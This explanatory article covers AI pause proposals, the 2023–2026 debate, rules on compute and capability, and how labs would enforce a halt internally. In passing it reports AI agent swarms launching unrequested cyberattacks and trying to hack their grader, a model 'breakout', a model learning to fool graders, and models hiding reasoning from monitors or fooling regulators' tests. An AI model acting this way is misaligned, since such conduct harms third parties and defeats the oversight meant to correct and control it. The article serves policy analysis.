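# The Practical Requirements for an AI Pause

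## What an AI pause is and how it became a live proposal

An AI pause is a halt to training AI models beyond a stated limit, for a set time or until some condition is met. It would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and to the few companies, known in the field as labs, that can afford to build them. These labs include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the West and Moonshot in China. Supporters of a pause want time to learn how to control such models and for governments to catch up. Opponents doubt that anyone could enforce a pause, or fear that the least careful developers would keep training.

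The idea of an AI pause first drew wide attention in 2023, but the labs kept training models. It came back in 2026, after AI models had begun to do a good part of the work of building their successors. This time, the heads of several labs supported a weaker version.

### How labs make a frontier model

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it produces from a given input. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the lab has the model predict each next fragment in an enormous body of text and other data, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant.

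Post-training comes next. Its main method is reinforcement learning, in which the lab sets the model tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage produces much of a model's skill as an agent, a system that carries out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. The lab then tests the model and uses it internally, often before anyone outside has seen it. Release is the last step and is optional. Some labs sell access to a model on their own servers and keep the weights secret, while others publish the weights for anyone to download.

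Compute, the computing power that training consumes, is what makes all this expensive. Labs measure a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of text fragments. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one AI chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would finish in roughly 17 days. A run like that needs a large building, a serious power supply and thousands of specialised chips, all of which an inspector can look for. The finished weights, on the other hand, would fit on a portable hard drive. Whoever copies that file can run the model and train it further without ever repeating the 17 days.

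Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which can then do the same. It matters for a pause because it happens through a lab's internal use of its models, so a lab could continue it for a year without releasing anything.

### Pausing, pacing, banning, delaying

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, reports that David Manheim, a policy researcher who took part, was surprised by how misleading the debate's terms were. He thought many opponents were against something different from what supporters had in mind. The same confusion is still easy to fall into, because at least four different proposals have similar names.

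Under an AI pause, nobody trains models beyond a set limit. The limit can be an amount of compute, or it can depend on a model's capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that all frontier developers pause certain research and development if tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Training continues, but labs spend longer on safety work between advances. This is politically milder than a halt but may be harder to check. Inspectors enforcing a halt have to find out whether a forbidden training run is taking place, whereas enforcing a pace means deciding how fast is too fast, which requires a measure of capability that all the parties accept.

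A ban on superintelligence would forbid AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly every field. It has no built-in end date, and it might leave current training alone, depending on where lawmakers drew the line. Delaying a release only keeps a finished model from the public, and the lab can still use it to build the next one. A single lab may also delay its own training, which slows that lab but doesn't bind others. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had done this.

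### From the open letter to the lab leaders

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Thousands of people eventually signed it. They asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no major lab announced a halt.

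Even people who feared AI did not much like the request. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find one participant to argue for a plain six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Labs probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance in one sudden jump when it ended instead of gradually, a problem known as compute overhang. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to comply and therefore to lose ground.

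The debaters proposed different alternatives. Some wanted to save the pause for the moment just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most informative models to study, and to make it last only as long as the leading country's lead. Manheim wanted a pause that would last until a regulator was in place. Others wanted a total stop. They agreed at least in part on how a pause would work. Governments would forbid models above a compute threshold, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that did not take part.

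The subject returned in June 2026, when Anthropic, worried about recursive self-improvement, argued that the world would benefit from having an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, was unpersuaded. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research disputing that self-improving software leads to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

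A month later, the concern had spread well beyond one company. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, who ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask for a slowdown. The statement drew attention because its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and Amodei himself. These people have an unusually good view of how fast the work is moving and could slow it themselves, but they say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which each lab might prefer that all of them slow down but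 would fall behind if it did so alone. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, warned in a personal comment that a bad implementation could make things worse.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, writing on X that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon had spent three years at the two companies, but only the last four months at Anthropic, and he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He was more measured in the interview that Mills (2026) published the next day in *Scoop*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared the direction things were taking: "If you're under pressure to race, you have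 to cut corners." His resignation is therefore better evidence about the incentives inside labs than about any particular lapse. It carried more weight because of a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what their developers intend. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

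On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the lab xAI, backed him the same day (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

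Posts on social media are easy to make, and within two days Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that there was still pressure to accelerate. Anthropic was preparing to go public. OpenAI also wanted to, but said it would hold off for the year while it continued its safety work.

### What Amodei proposed, and why

Amodei (2026) explains his change of mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Unchecked, that process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

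His other reason is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of that summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was among those affected. The agents also tried to hack the grader, the system that scored their performance, and Amodei describes them as "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months another such swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast assumes that agents will become far more capable within the year and that their behaviour will not improve to match. The incident does show that the behaviour is real. Anthropic disclosed a breakout of its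 own within about a week of OpenAI's, and both companies suspended some of their evaluations while they added monitoring.

Amodei says he did not want to slow down in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviors directly. He thinks an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk.

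His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside assessors continuing access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators, from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
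2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The first step is therefore the only one that two rival labs have promised to take, and a lab can take it without anyone else's permission. Amodei ranks the possible agreements within the third step by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release is harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is harder still.

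### Where people disagree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for more than two decades, wants a long international halt and has drafted an agreement for one. The argument for such a halt is that even supervised progress may be unsafe. If an advanced model can fool the regulator who tests it, or do harm from inside the test environment, a licensing system approves the models it should stop. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended such a halt in the 2023 debate.

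Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also argues that pacing does not go far enough. After Amodei's first essay, he wrote that a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon should stop the car rather than slow from 90 km/h to 50. In his second essay, in late November, Amodei said that in the meantime Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the comparison so that the driver slows only to 85 km/h. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step.

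Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In early December he said he would support a pause only if it were verifiable and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He doubted even then that such an agreement could last, and preferred broader measures such as national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

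OpenAI's position is close to this but leaves open the possibility of stopping. Altman says pacing does not mean stopping, yet the policy text his company published days before Amodei's essay refers to determining "when and how development should slow or stop" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes any coordinated slowdown, although his chief AI scientist signed the July statement.

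The White House's main objection is competition with China. David Sacks, the investor who has advised President Trump on AI, likewise argues that if America slows and China does not, America gives away its lead and gets no safety in return. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei accepts much of the premise about China, but he disagrees with the White House over whether a verifiable deal is worth seeking and how much the United States can slow down before reaching one. He disagrees with MIRI about how dangerous the next few models are likely to be. Manheim similarly concluded that most of the disagreement in the 2023 debate was over predictions and very little was over values.

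### Why the requirements depend on one another

Even if the United States and its allies adopted a pause, their labs obeyed it, and inspectors could spot any large training run, someone who stole the weights of the best model covered by the pause could still advance the frontier. The thief would already have the product of the largest run. Post-training could continue from there without any failure of the chip controls, because it needs far fewer chips and could take place in a facility that inspectors looking for giant clusters might well miss.

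A hidden data centre would undermine a pause even if every lab guarded its weights perfectly. Anthropic has acknowledged that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues in secret while others pause could inherit the lead. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) discusses this passage. Suspicion alone might end a pause, because a government that cannot rule out a secret training run by its rival has a reason to start its own, and labs that have stopped have a reason to ask when they can resume.

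Countries that don't join a pause could also undermine it. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, predicted that illegal labs in pausing countries would rent hardware in non-pausing countries and use it remotely, while the least safety-conscious researchers would take jobs with companies based there. A pausing country can apply its laws to the people in its illegal labs but not to the chips they rent abroad, and it may be unable to regulate either the researchers who take those jobs or the chips they use. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's own proposal amounts to a synchronised suspension across several countries, which would be unworkable without both the United States and China.

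The same links can also help. Stolen weights are less useful to a thief who cannot get chips, and a country is more likely to stay in an agreement if it can see that the others are complying. But then the parts have to be in place at about the same time. The NUS commentary points out that nuclear arms control relied on verified treaties, mutual inspection and a balance of power, which took decades to build and still have gaps. By contrast, Amodei estimated that a swarm that could seize the internet was 6–12 months away.

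## What a pause would forbid and what it would allow

A pause has to specify in writing what it forbids so that labs can obey it and inspectors can check that they do. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a ban on "dangerous training" would be of little use. The proposals circulating in late 2026 mostly rely on one or more of four kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | What triggers it | What stops | What may continue |
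|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | The planned size of a run, in FLOP | Any run above the limit | Smaller runs and the use of existing models |
| Limit on self-improvement | A new model clearly stronger than the last | Use of that model to build its successors, usually for a set time | Safety work, and research with older models |
| Capability threshold | A dangerous ability without matching safeguards | Training or deployment of that model | Work on safeguards, and models below the threshold |
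| Research ban | The subject of the research | Work on better ways to train general models | Narrow applications and the use of existing models |

Labs can get around a badly worded rule in several ways. They can improve models through post-training or distillation, neither of which needs another training run as large as the original. Many models also do better when given more compute while they work on a problem, which involves no training. Some research makes models both safer and more capable, so a lab can describe it as either safety or capabilities work.

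### A cap on training compute

The most exact cap is the one that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted for MIRI. They would rather limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a lab can estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts. Their draft has four main numbers, which they describe as best guesses:

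- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may carry out a post-training run of more than 10²³ FLOP.
- Anyone planning a run of more than 10²² FLOP must report it and get approval first.
- Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip) must stand in a declared facility under monitoring.

The first limit would require new models to be smaller than many that people already use. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about three times the limit. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments of data, would need six times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they expected models to be safe with the algorithms of 2025. They also wanted a margin, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a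 given ability requires.

The draft agreement sets a lower limit for post-training than for new training runs because of the models that already exist. By mid-2025, labs had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can try to stop anyone from heavily modifying them. Under the draft, any training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training, so a lab could not resume training an old model under the higher limit for new runs.

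Scher and colleagues set the 10²² threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a lab would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, so either country could hold it up by not responding. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI text, was more lenient and treated a run as approved if the international agency did not respond within 30 days.

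The limit of 16 chips is meant to back up the limits on FLOP. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's rated speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day

10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A thousand chips would finish that run in 29 days, but sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take five years. By then the model would probably be obsolete, so a group of chips small enough to escape registration is nearly useless for forbidden pretraining.

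The chip limit protects the pretraining cap well but the two lower limits rather poorly. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is a tenth of the pretraining cap, so 16 unregistered chips would reach it in about six months, and someone with a stolen or published frontier model might well wait that long. The same chips would take about 18 days to complete a run of 10²² FLOP, which is supposed to need approval. (Scher and colleagues say around a week, assuming the chips run at full rated speed.)

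Distillation gets past a cap on size even more easily, because the learning that takes the most compute has already happened in the model that supplies the outputs. Inspectors might notice a copied dataset in a run large enough to need approval, but nobody would inspect smaller runs. However, distillation mostly spreads existing abilities. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count this in favour of an American slowdown, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill from and worse algorithms and models to steal.

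The cap does not directly limit the compute used to run models. A lab could let an existing model think for longer, or set thousands of copies to work together, without starting a training run. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that OpenAI's o-series, models that reason at length before answering, were an early sign of trouble for their approach. They added that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would be more invasive. If Amodei is right that AI now does much to speed up the development of its successors, a cap adopted today would probably need such controls from the start.

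### A limit on using new models to build their successors

Labs have used models for years to write data-filtering code and to make the mathematics on their chips more efficient, and few people want to ban that. Amodei (2026) worries about the far end of the same range, "full" recursive self-improvement, which runs with no human intervention or understanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he makes a speed limit on it one of his five principles for legislation.

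The proposal quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day trial, in the wording Häggström quotes, covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

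Under that wording, much of Anthropic's work could continue from the first day. The company could test the new model for dangerous behaviour and use it to study alignment or strengthen its security. Its researchers could keep working on capabilities with the previous model, and the company could keep training. The exception for safety work makes the wait easier for a lab to accept, but someone has to judge what each piece of research is aimed at.

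A stricter design avoids most of that judgement. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes forbidding every internal use of a new model except safety testing during a waiting period. The wait would start when the lab files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those of swarms or long tasks, take longer to surface. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model already at large. The drawback is that the new model could not help with alignment research during the wait.

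Post-training makes it hard to say when a model counts as new. A lab that improves its model slightly every week may never produce one that is "significantly" better than last week's. Under annawang's design, the wait applies as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last version that completed its wait, so small improvements add up. A lab may keep training a version's own weights during the wait, because this does not count as use. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought labs would then submit fewer versions for testing, and that improved methods would accumulate and take effect all at once when training resumed.

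A lab would have other loopholes. It could distill the new model into a successor once the wait ended. During the wait, it could compensate by running more copies of the old model for longer. It could also obey the rule on its main servers while using the new model on unmonitored machines. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) considers this a weakness of essentially any limit on what goes into AI research.

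Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause as soon as possible, and has used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much delay these proposals would cause. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every incremental improvement. Häggström reaches a delay of similar scale without a model. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that only six more generations of Claude remain before the level he fears, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

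Anthropic's other voluntary step seems to have even less effect on speed. The company is delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and thinks the estimate is slightly low. Research continues while the pretraining run waits, so a pause worded to stop only the largest runs may stop less than it appears to.

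A freeze would be stricter than a wait, which only delays the use of each new model in AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a freeze as a capability level above which labs may not use models for that research at all. The strongest models would stay excluded for as long as the freeze lasted. A freeze also requires an agreed measure of capability, and people have been trying to write rules based on one since at least 2023.

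### A block that depends on capability

*Coordinated Pausing* dates from that year. *Coordinated Pausing* lays out a scheme in five steps:

1. Labs test their frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its lab stops training and deploying it, and stops work on similar models.
3. Other labs learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
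4. The first lab contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Labs resume when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who devised the scheme, proposed four versions of it. Labs could take part voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, share a single auditor, or act under a legal duty. In every version, the labs would also stop publishing related research. They were less sure whether the labs should stop doing that research altogether.

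Alaga and Schuett left the scheme's two most important terms undefined: how bad a test result had to be to count as a failure, and how alike two models had to be for one's failure to stop work on the other. They wanted a high threshold for failure because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models would pass. This was still fairly theoretical at the time, because the evaluation group ARC Evals had tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude and concluded that they lacked the dangerous capabilities in question.

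Amodei's version would block models that, in the words Ortutay quotes, "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A lab whose safeguards keep up with its models would never have to stop. Under the 2023 scheme, labs would pause first and add safeguards afterwards, and one lab's bad result would also halt its competitors. Amodei would instead have companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests. The government could then block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

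This goes further than the framework Anthropic proposed in June, which would have let the government block or delay deployments (Quartz, 2026). That framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The FLOP threshold is ten times MIRI's cap, but it only determines which models need testing. The framework named four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that automated AI research was included because it could amplify the other three.

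A capability rule should in principle handle post-training and distillation better than a FLOP cap, because it concerns what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into making it. In practice it works only if testers retest the model after each round of post-training and also test distilled copies. A small company that distilled a dangerous model might fall outside Anthropic's size thresholds. Test results also depend partly on how much run-time compute the testers are willing to use, since a model that fails to break into a network with an hour's computing might succeed with a week's.

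Labs can test partly trained versions, but a threshold also often applies only once the dangerous model exists and somebody has to guard its weights. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block, but doubts that today's risk assessment methods can avoid contested judgement calls. He would rather limit the compute used for capability research.

### A ban on certain research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, although they call doing so "normally a bad idea." They reason that AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They are especially concerned about sudden jumps in algorithms. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress.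 Another such invention could undermine a compute cap with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might need too few chips to be detected through a registry.

The ban would cover work toward more capable general models and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. The draft's definition of frontier methods includes network designs, training algorithms, and ways of selecting or generating data, so it covers post-training and probably most distillation. Narrow systems built for one application would stay legal. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately change what the ban covers, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

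The same definition leaves out methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting. A much better way to organise a thousand copies of an existing model might therefore fall outside the definition, though it could matter as much as a new training algorithm. The drafters could add run-time methods, but the ban would then start to cover ordinary software companies that build products on top of models.

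A research ban is also the hardest of the four to quantify, because small experiments need few chips and their main product is an idea. Inspectors would have to rely largely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a lab trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is hard to classify under a pause because it can make a model both less likely to give harmful answers and more useful. *Coordinated Pausing* includes it in the training that must stop when a model fails its tests, but also recommends it as one way to make the failed model safe. An inspector would need to know whether a given run served to make the model safer or more useful, and it might do both.

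The four rules depend on this distinction to very different degrees. A compute cap mostly avoids it, because the cap forbids runs above the limit whatever their purpose, though MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations. Under Amodei's waiting period, whether a lab may use its new model depends on the purpose. Under a capability threshold, the distinction matters once a lab wants to repair a model that the government has blocked. A research ban depends almost entirely on it.

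One way to settle doubtful cases is to count them all as capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of a lab's compute that goes to capability research. In the web version, Dean and Larsen (2026) count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms, filtering data, and running models internally to help with either. They admit that they have no crisp definition, but argue that they don't need one as long as nobody can use the "safety" share to advance capabilities much. Counting work this broadly removes the incentive to relabel capability research as safety work, but it also makes some useful safety work compete with capability research for the same limited compute.

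They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay rapid self-improvement by about a year, several times the delay they expect from a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. elifland and romeo think the cap is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, but would ideally have both, because the cap slows things immediately and the waiting period has more lasting benefits.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some reason to take the overlap between safety and capability research seriously. In its economic model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside, except where safety work also advances capability. The model cannot measure how large this overlap is in a real lab.

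### Which services would continue

For most users, a pause would mainly mean that new versions stopped arriving. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep running their existing chatbots and coding assistants on chips in monitored facilities, including models that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They could also make modest updates within the post-training limit. Self-driving cars and medical technology could get exemptions, some for training runs above the main cap. Anyone could still train a small model with under 10²² FLOP without asking permission.

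Customers might get more computing power than before. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a slower lab, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51% as capability research shrinks. Gan's model includes the opposite case, where the extra safety research uses compute that would have served customers. The effect on prices and waiting times therefore depends on whose compute is cut.

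A waiting period like Amodei's would not affect existing services. Under Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme, however, if one model failed its tests, labs would be expected to restrict access to similar models already on sale, so a business could lose a model it relied on because another company's model had failed. Labs cannot restrict access to a model once they have published its weights, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participating labs to keep frontier weights private.

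## How a lab would stop its own staff and AI agents

Whichever rule a government or a group of labs adopted, each lab would have to turn it into instructions for thousands of employees and for AI agents, which at Anthropic now work more hours than the employees do. No frontier lab is known to have stopped all its capability work, but some have stopped parts of it. The clearest case is the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026.

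### Anthropic's delay

Amodei postponed the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to give the company time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. He said no particular incident prompted the decision. The delay will last longer if he is not satisfied with the progress by January. In recent months Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the work of running trained models efficiently) to alignment and security. It is now moving more than 100 others from the same teams, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

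Much of the lab kept working on capabilities. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay". Researchers can test ideas on small models in December and use the best ideas to improve the delayed January run. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited the internal use of one model until it had done more testing. KIberblick's *Anthropic verschiebt nächstes Modelltraining* (2026), a German news report, lists the delayed training and the delayed releases separately because readers easily confuse them. The limits on internal use and the 14-day wait for new models can both slow research inside the lab.

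Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. METR had recently examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Ortutay reports. At that rate, six weeks of work would produce about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025. But Anthropic is losing six weeks of only one kind of work, which is why Lifland estimated that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a few days.

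The delay was voluntary. Anthropic chose what to delay, decides what counts as enough progress, and could start the run at any time without breaking any law or agreement. Amodei also writes that "we would stop" if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would make that judgement itself too. The delay was still more than some observers expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus a month earlier that it would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would take further steps only if the whole industry did.

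Outsiders cannot confirm much of this, and KIberblick points out that the information comes from Anthropic. They cannot tell whether the run would otherwise have been ready in November, and a lab short of chips or data could announce a delay it was going to have anyway. Outsiders also cannot see where the chips meant for the run went, whether the reassigned employees still help their old teams, or how large an experiment can get before Anthropic counts it as pretraining.

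### How many people an order has to reach

Anthropic has grown quickly. It had 300 employees in 2023, when OpenAI had 770, according to The Information. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, a report on a staff survey from August 2025, puts the figure at 3,000. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* gives roughly 5,000 for June 2026, which is the least certain of these numbers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people too, but firm recent counts are hard to find.

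Most of these people sell, support or build products, and a pause on training would barely affect their work. The number who work on frontier training is not public, but it can be roughly estimated from the reassignments. Anthropic has moved perhaps 150 people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. Those teams must still be able to start a frontier run in January, so they have probably lost less than a third of their members. Anthropic would probably not have announced a transfer of less than a tenth. The teams therefore had between 450 and 1,500 members before the transfer, or about 10% to 30% of the company's staff. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind are similar, an order to stop training at all three labs would have to reach between 1,000 and 5,000 specialists.

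### From the order to the chips

Someone has to have the authority to give the order. At Anthropic, different people have done so. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team directed a company-wide effort in April 2026 to strengthen the lab's defences, which took priority over other work, including research. Amodei announced the November delay. Under a legal pause, the lab would also need a named person responsible for compliance, because staff can break even a rule they agree with.

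Anthropic tries never to train a model on its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, because such training could teach the model to hide its real reasoning. This year the company found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique of the company, offers what its author calls wild speculation that many groups were building training environments in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was directly responsible for checking them all. A pause would have the same weakness, and some staff would also want to get around the pause.

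The lab then has to enforce the order on its chips. Researchers usually start a large run by submitting a job to a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns chips to each one according to the priority and quota of the team that sent it. To stop a project, an administrator sets its quota to zero, cancels its waiting jobs and ends the ones that are running. The lab also has to prevent the team from submitting the same work under another project's name, for example by having the scheduler refuse any job above a certain size that lacks an approval code.

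A limit on the size of each job is easy to evade, since labs regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can resume training from them. At 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day, a three-day job on 1,000 chips uses about 10²³ FLOP. Ten such jobs in a row, each starting from the last one's checkpoint, would reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴. The scheduler therefore has to add up the compute from every job that contributed to a model. Checkpoints can also help a lab comply. In February, Anthropic saw signs that an unreleased model was learning to fool its graders, so it went back to an earlier checkpoint and discarded three days of training.

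Permissions are a second barrier, in case someone gets past the scheduler. A person who cannot read the weights or change the training code cannot do much with spare chips. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts, both human and automated, that have standing access to systems holding weights. It did this for security, but the change would also make a stop order easier to enforce. Access that expires unless someone renews it is better still, because the lab doesn't have to remember to revoke it.

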